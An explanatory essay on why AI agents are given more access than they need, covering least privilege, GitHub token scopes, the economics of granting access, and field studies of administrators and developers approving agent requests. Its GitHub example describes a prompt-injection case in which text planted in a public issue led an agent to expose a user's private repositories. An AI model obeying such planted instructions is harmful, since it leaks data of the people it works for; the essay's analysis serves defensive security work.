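# Why organizations give AI agents more access than they need, and what has reduced it

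## What permission creep means for AI agents

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of access that an account no longer needs. For example, an employee who moves from payroll to sales might gain access to the sales records and keep access to the payroll records. Software can accumulate access in the same way, and the needs of AI agents are unusually hard to predict. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials, which chooses its own actions towards a goal. A coding agent can read a bug report, edit the code, run the tests and submit the change. At each step, another system allows or blocks the action based on the account, key or token behind the request, usually without information about the task. An agent whose account can delete a database can therefore delete it even when the user asked only for a summary.

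A permission is an allowed operation on a resource, such as reading one database. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, write it as an operation–resource pair, so permissions can be counted. Reading and writing the same repository counts as two permissions, as does reading two repositories. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator assigns to an identity. A token is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password, and its scope is the set of operations and resources it covers. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* defines scopes as "named groups of permissions" (OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password). GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that a scope can limit what the user could already do but never add to it, so an agent working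 for a senior engineer can end up with much more access than the same agent working for an intern.

A non-human identity is an account, role, key or token used by software rather than a person. Identity and access management (IAM) refers to the systems and rules that determine what each identity may do.

The standard for judging excess access is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error could affect only what the privileges allowed. They also wanted to reduce auditing, since only the programs that hold a privilege need to be checked for its misuse.

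Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, helps explain why excess access persists. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to allow it, because people quickly notice when a program fails for lack of access but may not notice in normal use when it has access it shouldn't. They were writing about flaws in the protection mechanism, but the same reasoning applies equally to access granted carelessly. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They also called changes in authorization over time a severe complication, and such changes are routine for an agent that takes on a new task every hour.

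### How an agent comes to hold access

An agent often uses its user's identity. The user signs in or pastes in a token, and the agent then acts with the user's access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025. These agents need account credentials, keys for online services and local files to operate on a user's behalf. Using the user's identity can also be the convenient default. The code-hosting company GitHub runs a hosted connector for agents that replaces hand-made tokens with one sign-in, with "scopes handled for you", in GitHub's words.

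A team can instead let everyone's agents work through one shared service account. GitHub (2026) announced a mode of its connector that comes close to this. A company runs one copy for a whole team, and each request can carry the requesting user's own token. If a request has no token, the connector uses a single stored one. These requests all have the same access, whoever made them, so a team that relied on the stored token would need one broad enough for the member who needs the most access. Sharing an account also makes the record of who did what less clear. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the identity that receives authorizations "the unit of accountability", and a shared account combines several people into one unit.

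Security guidance favors giving the agent its own identity. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends a dedicated identity with a named owner and an explicit purpose, and roles that cover only the resources the agent's tasks require. Microsoft says its Azure platform creates an identity for the agent, to which the agent's roles attach, and issues a scoped token when the agent calls a tool. A separate identity does not fully settle whose access the agent uses, because Compass Security, a security firm, lists three ways for such an agent to sign in: as itself, on behalf of a user, or through a user account of its own. Public guidance is also unfinished. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project at the US standards agency NIST that uses "SI" for AI, is still soliciting comments.

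An agent with its own identity can still have more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a general-purpose agent handles very different tasks, so a fixed set of permissions large enough for all of them will often exceed what any one task requires.

The remaining route to permission creep is the approval prompt, a request for a person to allow the agent's next action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. Some of the proposed systems offer a fixed menu like a mobile phone's, with the options "Always", "Once" and "Never". Choosing "Always" creates a standing rule, while "Once" does not. The rule adds no permissions to the token, but it lets the agent use the token for the actions it covers without a person's approval each time. The commercial agents differed widely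 in the early summer of 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, they could not set a policy for the browser at all. People also tend to grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

### Granted, used and needed

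However an agent gets access, three sets of permissions describe that access: those it has been granted, those it has used, and those its tasks need. The excess is the set of granted permissions that its tasks don't need.

IAM systems store the permissions an agent has been granted, and activity logs record the ones it uses. No system records which permissions the agent needed, meaning the smallest set with which it could have done the task. Determining that set requires judgment about what the user meant and what other ways there were to do the task, including ones that aren't in any log because the agent never tried them.

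The practical substitute is to subtract the permissions an agent has used from those it was granted and treat the remainder as excess. This can understate or overstate the excess. If an agent reads a project's entire source code to summarize its bug reports, the log records that it used its permission to read code, so the subtraction counts that permission as justified even though the task didn't require it. This case is plausible, since Parkinson and colleagues note that agents often pick a more powerful tool where a weaker one would do. Conversely, a permission to restore a backup may go unused for eleven months and be essential in the twelfth, yet the subtraction counts it as excess for most of the year. Unused access is good evidence of excess, especially over a long period, but it doesn't measure excess directly.

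Even the permissions an agent has been granted are hard to list completely. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the surrounding systems to do, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. A tool server is the program that carries out the agent's requests, and it may hold a powerful token of its own. An auditor who lists only the roles attached to the agent will miss any such token and undercount the agent's permissions.

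### Breadth, duration and the growth of excess

Over-provisioning happens when someone initially grants an agent more access than it needs, such as forty permissions for a job that takes two. Permission creep happens later, and it can happen without anyone making an unreasonable decision. For example, an agent starts with permission to read one project's issues. In the second week it has to repair some code, so its owner adds permission to write. A month later it helps with another project and gets access there too. Each addition met a real need at the time, but nobody removed any of them afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues warn about this accumulation of individually reasonable additions, and they observe that the roles and identities underneath agents change slowly and are reviewed "periodically, if at all".

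If an agent has forty permissions, an auditor needs the dates of the grants to tell whether it was over-provisioned on the first day or gained four permissions a month for ten months through creep. The two problems need different remedies. A more careful first grant does not prevent creep, and if permissions are cleaned up only once a year, an agent that starts with too much access can keep it for up to a year.

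Standing privilege is access that an identity holds all the time, whether or not it is using it. It has a breadth (how many permissions) and a duration (how long the identity holds them), and multiplying the two gives a rough measure in permission-hours:

| | Held for 24 hours | Held for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 permissions | 960 | 40 |
| 2 permissions | 48 | 2 |

An agent that holds 40 permissions around the clock accumulates 960 permission-hours a day, 480 times as many as an agent that holds 2 permissions for only the hour it works. The first agent holds 20 times as many permissions for 24 times as long, so an organization that reduces only the number or only the duration leaves most of the other excess in place. Narrower scopes reduce the number of permissions, and just-in-time access, which an agent receives when a task needs it and loses soon after, reduces how long the agent holds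 them. Long-lived credentials, meaning keys or tokens that stay valid until someone revokes them, let access last indefinitely.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more refined version called authority-time, which is the authority an agent holds above its baseline, added up over the length of a task. They also suggest weights, since a plain count gives reading a file the same weight as changing who may read it. Their illustrative weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They admit the numbers are arbitrary, but some weighting of this kind is surely better than none. A low total limits exposure more than it limits harm, because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds.

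### Summarizing one repository's issues

For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. A repository stores a software project, and its issues are bug reports and requests for changes. The agent can reach GitHub through the GitHub MCP server, a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the agent needs two read-only tools on that repository for this task.

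Suppose the user connects the agent with a classic personal access token, the older of GitHub's two kinds. The setup instructions from GitHub (2026) advise granting only necessary permissions, but also tell users to enable those they "feel comfortable granting", which is a different test. The user has little choice with a classic token, because the instructions list the "repo" scope as a requirement even for tools that only read issues, and that scope grants read and write access to code in public and private repositories. GitHub's list of scopes has no read-only version for private repositories, so the user cannot limit the agent to reading issues there.

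When the server starts, it looks up the token's scopes and hides the tools that the token doesn't permit. The "repo" scope leaves most of them available. Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that the agent can then use, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. If the user can access 50 repositories, as in their example, the agent has up to 2,000 permissions but needs only two.

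Classic tokens can also remain valid indefinitely, as GitHub (2022) acknowledged when it introduced their replacement. GitHub removes tokens that go unused for a year (*Managing your personal access tokens*), but an agent that runs every week will never trigger that rule. The server's read-only mode disables the writing tools but leaves the token unchanged, so the agent can still read every private repository, and any other program that gets the token can still write.

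Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that text planted in a public issue could lead an agent with such broad access to expose its user's private repositories. The researchers staged the attack on repositories they had set up themselves, and it did not depend on a bug in the GitHub MCP server's code. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's account.

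Suppose the user creates a fine-grained token instead. On GitHub's form, the user chooses an expiry date, the owner of the resources, the repositories, and a level of access for each of several dozen permissions. The user picks one repository and read access to its issues. The token doesn't give access to that repository's code if the repository is private, although every fine-grained token includes read access to all public repositories on GitHub. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack.

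Then the user asks the agent to fix a failing build, and the agent has to write code. With a fine-grained token, the server shows all its tools and GitHub rejects any calls the token does not permit, so the agent may not discover the limit until it gets an error partway through the job. The user then has to return to the settings and work out which permissions the fix requires. If an organization owns the repository and requires approval for new tokens, a replacement token can read only public resources until an administrator approves it. Fine-grained tokens cannot be used to call GitHub's Checks API (the interface for automated test results), access several organizations at once, or contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member. For these tasks, GitHub's documentation directs users to the classic token.

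Invariant Labs, which recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, concedes that token permissions often impose "rigid constraints that limit an agent's functionality". It has an interest in saying this because it sells a competing form of control, but the build repair supports the claim. Researchers have prototyped credentials limited to a single task, which would save the user from having to change permissions on the settings page. Without them, a user who loses patience and pastes in a classic token gives the agent too much access in one step. A more careful user widens the fine-grained token gradually, first to allow writing code and then to include a second repository, but that agent also ends up with too much access if nobody narrows the token again.

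## The economics of granting too much access

A user who loses patience and pastes in a classic token may be making a reasonable choice. An agent that lacks a permission stops, and someone on the team has to fix the problem that day, whereas a permission the agent doesn't need usually causes no trouble. In rare cases, an attack or a mistake involving the extra permission causes a loss, but much of that loss falls on other people, such as the rest of the company or customers whose data leaked. A team that considers only the consequences for itself will often grant too much access, even if it weighs them carefully.

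### The team's calculation

Let q be the chance that the agent will need a certain permission in the coming year, and D the cost of the delay if the permission is missing. Let p be the chance of misuse in the same year, L the loss that misuse would cause, and s the share of that loss that the team bears. The team grants the permission when

q × D > s × p × L

The left side is the expected cost of withholding the permission, and the right side is the team's own expected loss from granting it. As a hypothetical example, suppose q is 2%, D is $400, p is 0.01% and L is $500,000.

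| Share of the loss the team bears | Expected cost of withholding | Team's expected cost of granting | Team's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $5 | Grant |
| 100% | $8 | $50 | Withhold |

Granting stops benefiting the team when its share reaches 16%, because 16% of $50 is $8. Below that share, the team gains slightly by granting, while everyone affected, taken together, loses $42 on average. If the team grants 40 such permissions, it gains $120 and the group as a whole loses $1,680.

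Some excess access is worth granting even when the team pays all the costs itself. If q were 15%, withholding a permission would cost $60 on average and granting it would cost $50, so the team should grant it even though the agent will probably never use it. A grant wasn't necessarily a mistake just because the permission went unused.

The rule covers one permission at a time, which can understate the danger. Parkinson and colleagues point out that many risks come from combinations of permissions, such as access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with only two of these may be fairly safe, and a team that judges the third in isolation will underestimate p and L.

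The share s also tends to shrink as the loss grows, so personal incentives are weakest for the largest losses. An employee who approves a grant can lose at most a bonus or a job. If the job is worth $50,000 to the employee, that is 10% of a $500,000 loss but only 0.1% of a $50 million loss.

### How agents change the terms

Agents raise q for many permissions because their tasks vary and can change partway through. They also raise p, because an employee usually ignores a spare permission and needs a motive to abuse it, whereas an agent may follow instructions that an attacker planted, as in the GitHub attack. The attacker can then use any permission the agent holds, including those it has never needed. L can rise because an agent may reach several systems in one run and do damage before anyone can step in.

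The effect on D is less clear. A refusal can halt a job that nobody is watching, so a problem that takes two minutes to fix may delay the job overnight. But an agent may find another way to do the job, and software may be able to grant the missing permission automatically. If just-in-time access cut D from $400 to $4, withholding the permission would cost 8 cents on average, and even the team that bears 10% of the loss would withhold it.

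The team's share of the loss depends on who runs the agent. Someone who runs one on a personal laptop, where it can reach only personal files, bears nearly all of the loss. An employee whose agent works through a shared account may bear very little, because the log may not show whose request caused the damage.

These changes can make the team's decision much more costly without changing it. Suppose agents multiply both q and p by five. The team then compares $40 with $25 and still grants access, but the average net loss to everyone affected rises from $42 to $210.

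### Who bears the loss

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, centers on the share s, though it doesn't use that name. Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness. His main example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

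A comparison of four countries can't rule out that other differences between their banking systems explain the result. But it is evidence against the idea that US banks were safer simply because they spent more on security, and it is consistent with Anderson's general claim that problems arise when the party able to protect a system isn't the party that suffers if it fails.

Anderson also discussed excess privilege in Windows NT, a Microsoft operating system of the 1990s. It had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privilege or needed equally dangerous services. He attributed this to competition for developers, because a platform gains from having many applications and compulsory security would have made them harder to write. The same reasoning applies to companies that make connectors for agents. A connector that works immediately with one broad scope will probably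 attract more users than one that makes them choose among ten narrow scopes. Anderson didn't measure how much this mattered to developers, so his explanation is plausible but untested on this point.

Economists call a side effect on third parties an externality. Anderson credits the economist Hal Varian with observing that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers from attack but not even $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later account, puts the first figure at $20, so the amounts are best read as illustrations. Varian proposed raising s, in the terms of the rule, by charging the operators of the networks the attacks came from, who could then put pressure on their users.

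Unlike Anderson's banks and customers, a team and its employer belong to the same organization. The employer can tell its teams to count the whole loss from a breach and discipline those that don't, so the externality is weaker within a company than between companies. It persists wherever a team's budget and reputation depend on finishing work and someone else bears the loss from a breach.

### When caution costs more than the harm

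Teams might also grant generous access because restricting it takes more effort than it saves, which could be true even if they bore every loss. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that computer users are often rational to ignore security advice for the same reason. If advice lowers a person's chance of harm by Δp, and the harm would cause a loss of H, following the advice is worthwhile only when the effort is worth less than Δp × H.

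Herley's estimates show how hard it is for a security precaution to save users more time than it takes. He assumed that phishing, in which a fake website steals a password, catches 0.37% of users a year and that each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, so the average user loses 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times as much as it would save even if it worked perfectly.

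He also explained that warnings about disasters persuade few people because security staff describe the worst case, while users respond to the average, which is smaller by a factor of 1/p. With the illustrative numbers above, that factor is 10,000. When a security officer warns of a $500,000 loss, the average cost is $50 a year, and the team pays only part of that.

Anderson's argument and Herley's call for different remedies. If a team grants too much access because others bear the loss, the company should make the team bear more of it. If withholding access is too expensive, the company should make narrow access easier to get. With D at $4,000 instead of $400, withholding would cost $80 and granting $50, so even a team that bore all of the loss would be right to grant.

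Herley's result doesn't apply easily to agents in companies, because he was writing about losses that were mostly small and often covered by someone else. US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorized bank transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and several large banks promised full refunds. A company whose agent leaks a customer database has no such limit on its losses. Herley also acknowledged that nobody knows how often most attacks succeed. Few teams have enough experience of misuse to tell whether p is 0.01% or 0.1%, but in the example the higher figure would raise the team's own expected loss from $5 to $50, and the team would then withhold the permission.

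### The compliance budget

The rule so far treats each delay as equally burdensome, but people may tolerate the first few interruptions and then lose patience. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, developed this idea from interviews with 17 employees at two large companies. They found that an employee's decision to follow a security policy depended on the actual and anticipated drawbacks and benefits for that employee. The compliance budget is the limited effort a person will put into security before compliance falls.

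The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* add two details from that work. The burden an employee perceived mattered more than the burden an observer could measure, and the perceived burden accumulated from task to task. A company that considers each new rule separately will therefore underestimate its effect. A three-minute permission form may seem trivial to its designer, but an engineer who has already dealt with password changes, encryption and software updates that morning may look for a way around it.

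Seventeen interviews can suggest why people stop complying, but they can't show where the limit lies or whether it works like a budget that people use up. Later, *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analyzed interviews with 126 employees and again identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules. The larger sample helps, but two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, and both studies relied on people's own explanations of their behavior.

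Applied to permissions, the idea implies that D rises with each refusal. A team that would tolerate one more interruption has a reason to ask for a single broad role if it expects five.

### Letting people take access and auditing them later

If advance approval is slow, a company can let employees extend their own access and check afterward whether they had a good reason. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) analyzes such a scheme with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. According to *A Longer Leash*, an article from Johnson's own school, the Tuck School of Business, each employee starts with a base level of access and can take more, or escalate, without waiting for approval. The company later audits these escalations and penalizes employees who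 abused the privilege.

Zhao and Johnson concluded that the right combination of audits and incentives can limit both excess access and missing access. Suppose, for illustration, that audits catch one in 20 unjustified escalations and the penalty costs the employee the equivalent of $1,000. Each unjustified escalation then costs the employee $50 on average, so someone who would gain only $8 of convenience from it will leave the data alone. An employee with a real need can get the data at once and has little to fear from an audit.

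The result depends on employees knowing and caring about the penalties, and on auditors being able to recognize abuse. Auditors would find it hard to recognize abuse by an agent, because no log records which permissions its task required. An agent also has no salary or career to protect, so a penalty can affect its behavior only through a person who is responsible for it and able to restrict it.

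Auditing after the fact also comes too late when the harm is immediate and irreversible. Zhao and Johnson advised against using escalation for a company's most sensitive information. A month that Johnson spent studying a large investment bank prompted their mathematical proof in support of the scheme, but a proof can't show how often real auditors would make mistakes.

### Putting a price on access

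A company can also charge for access when someone takes it. In the original example, the team ignores $45 of the $50 expected loss. If each grant also cost the team $45 from a budget it wanted to preserve, it would weigh the $8 benefit against the full $50 and withhold the permission. Unlike a ban, the charge would still let the team pay for a permission it had a 15% chance of needing, because the $60 benefit would exceed the $50.

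JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a version of this for secret documents in 2004. The panel had found that people were evading the existing rules. As The Washington Times (2004) reported, officials often underclassified documents to make them easier to carry between meetings. Imagery from Predator drones was unclassified, and troops improvised ways to protect it. The panel complained that nobody could adjust the balance between security and operational needs. The official who oversaw government secrecy broadly agreed, though he thought the battlefield differed greatly from the Washington bureaucracy.

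The JASON panel proposed measuring risk in tokens. Parkinson and colleagues quote its definition of one token as the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on a screen for a day. Riskier access would require more tokens, so an employee who only needed to read a document would have a reason not to request a paper copy. The panel suggested issuing new tokens each year, and an employee who needed more would have to ask a manager. By deciding how many tokens to issue, the organization could limit its total risk as well as the risk of each document.

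*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) says that the panel wanted to distribute tokens with as little disruption as possible but gave no detailed analysis of how to do so. The paper proposes that employees buy and sell tokens in an internal market. In its simulations, the market balanced risk and benefit better than either central allocation or a conventional system of clearance levels. A skeptic would question the simulations' assumptions that employees were rational and selfish and that someone could estimate risks and benefits reasonably well.

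Molloy and colleagues listed several objections to their own proposal. Employees might hoard tokens or collude, and someone who ran out might lose access to information needed for work. They also considered the objection that nobody can measure risk accurately, and replied that every access control system relies on guesses about risk and that a limit on tokens holds even if the guesses are wrong. This reply is only partly convincing because, although the limit does hold, prices that are too low can allow much more harm than the organization intended.

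*Budget-aware role based access control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) applied prices to roles. It was meant for settings such as healthcare, where an administrator can't foresee every legitimate need and authorized users may still misuse their access. As Parkinson and colleagues describe the design, each user receives a budget that expires at the end of a round and spends some of it whenever they use a permission. Going beyond their usual access costs a multiple of the normal price, and the multiple is infinite for combinations that the organization forbids, such as letting one person both request and approve a payment. More powerful roles cost more, which gives users a reason to choose weaker ones. Running out of budget prompts an audit.

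Salim and colleagues identified serious obstacles to their own design:

- Users would have to make a budgeting decision every time they needed access, which adds to the burden that leads people to evade controls in the first place.
- Users might spend whatever they had left at the end of a round, just to avoid losing it.
- Someone would have to put a price on every task.
- A high price could reveal to an attacker which resources were most valuable.

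The design also relies on users wanting to avoid an audit. Even with good prices, someone has to decide how much budget each person should get. Earlier work had mostly neglected this problem, according to *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control*. If the budget is too small, people may avoid access they need for their work, and if it's too large, the prices have no effect.

Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents would remove some of these obstacles, since software can compare prices on every action without tiring. They also note that audits would not deter an agent, so a system would have to cut off its access when the budget ran out. Their proposal for agents, elastic least privilege, cuts off access this way, but they have not yet tested whether agents would respond to prices.

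### Why removal lags

Even when a permission is no longer worth keeping, removing it may cost a team more than it saves. Suppose the agent in the original example goes a year without using its permission, and the team lowers q to 1%. Going without the permission would now cost the team an average of $4 a year, while keeping it costs the team $5. If finding the permission, working out what it was for and changing the role takes 15 minutes of time worth $80 an hour, the team spends $20 to save $1 a year. Counting everyone affected, removal would save $46 a year, and the work would pay for itself in about five months.

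The people who manage access also hear more about permissions they wrongly withhold than about ones they wrongly grant. With the original illustrative values, an administrator who withholds 1,000 permissions can expect about 20 complaints a year, one for each permission that turns out to be necessary, and the delays cost $8,000 a year. If the administrator grants all 1,000 instead, the company can expect one case of misuse every ten years. The misuse costs an average of $50,000 a year, but the administrator could easily change jobs before it happens. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing access by default rests on this imbalance.

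Someone who removes a permission also risks being blamed if the agent fails the next day, even if the permission had been unused for months. They get no credit if the removal prevents a breach, because nobody will know. Herley saw this problem with outdated security advice, which he compared to secret documents that nobody declassifies, "with all cost and no benefit to the person making the decision". The comparison fits permissions at least as well, because removing a permission can stop something from working, while withdrawing advice usually can't.

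### Four predictions

If this account is right, records of how organizations manage access should show four patterns.

1. Defaults should dominate. In the original example the team gains only $3 by making the better choice for itself, which pays for about two minutes of work at $80 an hour. Most people will therefore accept whatever the form or the setup instructions offer. This should hold for narrow defaults too, as long as the agent can do its first task. Evidence that teams routinely replace broad defaults with narrow ones, without anyone requiring it, would count against the prediction.

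2. Unused access should grow with age. Complaints lead teams to add permissions, and no similar pressure leads them to remove any, so older accounts should have more unused permissions than newer ones of the same type. If new accounts already have just as many, the excess came from over-provisioning at the start and creep added little.

3. More friction should yield broader grants. When each small extension of access means another wait or another prompt, people should ask for more at once or approve requests with less thought. The prediction applies to friction in getting narrow access. If broad access is the harder kind to get, people should ask for less of it.

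4. Unclear ownership should prevent removal. Someone who doesn't know what an account is for can't estimate q and risks the blame if something breaks, while a loss that belongs to no particular team gives nobody a reason to act. Accounts without a known owner should therefore keep unused access longer than accounts with one, even after a tool has flagged the excess.

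## Interviews and field studies of people who grant access

Long before AI agents, researchers asked administrators how they decided who could open a file, a door or a trading system. The answers support much of the economic account, especially its prediction that unused access grows over time. They also reveal a cause that the team's calculation leaves out. The person changing a permission often doesn't know what it is for or when it should end.

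### Administrators who don't hear when access should end

Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, interviewed 13 people who managed access at two universities and three nonprofits. Eight of the 11 interviews were about doors, keys and swipe cards, and three were about file systems.

The researchers found that two groups of people usually handled access. Policy makers decided who should have it but typically couldn't see or change the settings. Implementers could change the settings but relied on policy makers to tell them what to change and when. Six implementers recalled that nobody had told them about staff changes that should have altered someone's access. One of them, a network administrator whom the researchers call Ralf, tried to disable accounts as soon as their holders left, but his colleagues complained because they wanted the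 replacement to use the old account.

Implementers also disliked exceptions, or grants outside the normal rules. Ralf found it hard to remember they existed, and four implementers tried to ban them. A permission that a team adds so an agent can make one repair is such an exception and is just as easy to forget.

Regular reviews helped less than they might have. One administrator sent policy makers a monthly list of who had access. Two others, who received such lists, checked them only once or twice a year, although they wanted to check more often and sometimes found people who shouldn't have been on them. Ownership records also went out of date. One file administrator accepted approval only from a folder's recorded owner, who fairly often had left the university. This only partly supports the prediction about unclear ownership, because his difficulty arose when someone wanted new access,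 not when he was trying to remove it.

Access ended more reliably when nobody had to remember to revoke it. One university linked its swipe cards to the registrar's records, so people lost access automatically when they left. Another organization set an end date for temporary staff's access, though this occasionally locked someone out when plans changed and nobody told the administrator.

### Copied access and job changes

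Bauer and colleagues did not interview anyone at a for-profit company or a very large organization. Sinclair, Smith and colleagues studied large banks for *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), and some of them spent three weeks inside the security group of an investment bank. Large investment banks had thousands of systems and millions of different permissions, so it was hard to work out which ones a newcomer needed. A common solution was to request a copy of the permissions of "the most well-endowed person in the department".

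Copying a colleague's access for a new person also copies any permissions the colleague has accumulated and no longer needs, so the new person starts with too much access. This complicates the test proposed earlier, which compares old accounts with new ones. If teams set up new agents by copying an existing agent's role, the new accounts will have just as much unused access as the old ones, even though the excess came from permission creep.

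The banks rarely reduced anyone's permissions after a promotion or transfer. IT staff joked that they could trace a person's career through the permissions they had accumulated. Sinclair and colleagues heard of cases in which 50% to 90% of the people with access to a particular data store also had leftover access to information they no longer needed. These cases were secondhand and probably memorable, so they don't give a rate for banks in general. Leftover access can have severe consequences. Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee there had moved from monitoring trades to making them and kept access rights from the old job.

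The bank that hosted the researchers was finishing a review of permissions in the applications covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law on financial reporting. Employees first gave up access they knew they didn't need, and their managers then checked the rest. The review reduced most employees' active permissions by 30% to 50%. In the first stage, employees gave up 15% of their access to applications, more than the staff running the review expected. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that employees wanted to look good to the managers who would check next. This qualifies the claim that nobody gets credit for removing access, because a manager who reviews permissions can give that credit.

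The review also removed access that many employees needed. Some hadn't recognized a permission from its description, and others didn't know that one application depended on another. Meanwhile, one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 structural changes in a few months, so the reviewers could finish only by working from a snapshot.

Urgency is another reason organizations grant broad access, according to *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* (Sinclair and Smith, 2008), which collects anecdotes from finance, health care and energy. A contact in finance said that the need to grant access quickly had led to shared passwords and to controls so tangled that nobody knew who had access to what, or why. Several medical institutions let every clinician who signed in see every patient's records, because working out who needed which record was too complex and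 a patient could die if a clinician was refused access. Broad access may well be the right choice when a delay could be fatal. The security chief of a large US corporation reportedly began each day by working around policies his own group had introduced, which is harder to defend.

Sinclair and Smith acknowledged that solid data were hard to get because people who admit to breaking the rules can get into trouble. In a later thesis, *Access Control In and For the Real World* (2013), Sinclair drew on 52 participants from four companies and called current practice "dysfunctional at best".

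### From "access denied" to a broad grant

Administrators sometimes grant too much access while trying to unblock a legitimate user. Xu and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators resolve these problems in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, using cases from online forums and mailing lists. Many of the overly broad grants they found came from trial and error, which they attributed largely to uninformative error messages. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that 38.1% of those cases ended with a change that granted too much access. Administrators tend to post when they are stuck, so the share could be lower for routine fixes.

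Shen and colleagues describe a real case in which a user couldn't download a video from a file server. The log named the file and said "Permission Denied" but gave no reason, so the administrator began guessing:

1. The administrator opened the file's permissions to every user on the machine, which didn't help.
2. Changing the file's owner to the user who had signed in didn't help either.
3. The administrator then removed the list that restricted who could sign in to the server, which let all users in.

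The actual cause was a setting that blocked files whose names matched a certain pattern, and the safe fix was to change the pattern. An administrator who eventually finds that setting solves the user's problem, but the first and third changes remain unless someone reverses them. Excess access prompts no complaints, so such mistakes can go unnoticed for months until an attacker finds them, as Shen and colleagues warn. This last stage is the hardest to document because a forum discussion usually stops once the original problem is solved.

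The administrator's guesses were understandable, since many programs record little about refused access. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that, under normal settings, 14.1% to 64.7% of the places where a program could refuse access wrote nothing to the log. PostgreSQL, a database program, has 12 kinds of privilege, but many of its messages named only the table, not the missing privilege. An administrator who sees such a message has an obvious reason to grant all 12.

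The researchers then built a tool that adds the missing details to logs, and tested the improved logs with 32 administrators on six real problems. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original logs and one with the improved logs. They also diagnosed problems in 64.2% less time on average with the improved logs.

This is some of the best evidence on why people grant too much access. Nearly all the insecure fixes disappeared with better messages, even though the administrators bore no more of the loss from a breach. They therefore probably made many of the broad grants because they didn't know the narrow solution, rather than because they were indifferent to the risk. At least for this kind of mistake, making narrow access easier seems more promising than making teams bear the losses from breaches. Better messages could have a smaller effect at work, where a user is waiting and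 the administrator has other things to do.

When a coding agent's call fails, as in the build repair on GitHub, the user must likewise guess which permission is missing unless the error names it.

### How developers answer an agent's requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, provide the most detailed account so far of how people respond to agents. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used the interviews to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The questions about permissions went only to people who had noticed agents asking for permission, and 107 answered them.

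Among the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (answers could overlap). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. Other answers also suggest that people overrate their own care, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The researchers cite product data showing that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts.

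The survey also asked which requests people would be more or less willing to grant, and which they would never grant:

| Response | Request or condition | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Clearly limited scope | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant | Trust in the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
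| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | Request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Root access (full control of the machine) | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

Some of these preferences conflict. Nearly everyone was more comfortable with read-only access, but read-only access still lets an agent see the sensitive data that most respondents said they would never share. In the GitHub attack, for example, the danger began with the agent's ability to read private repositories.

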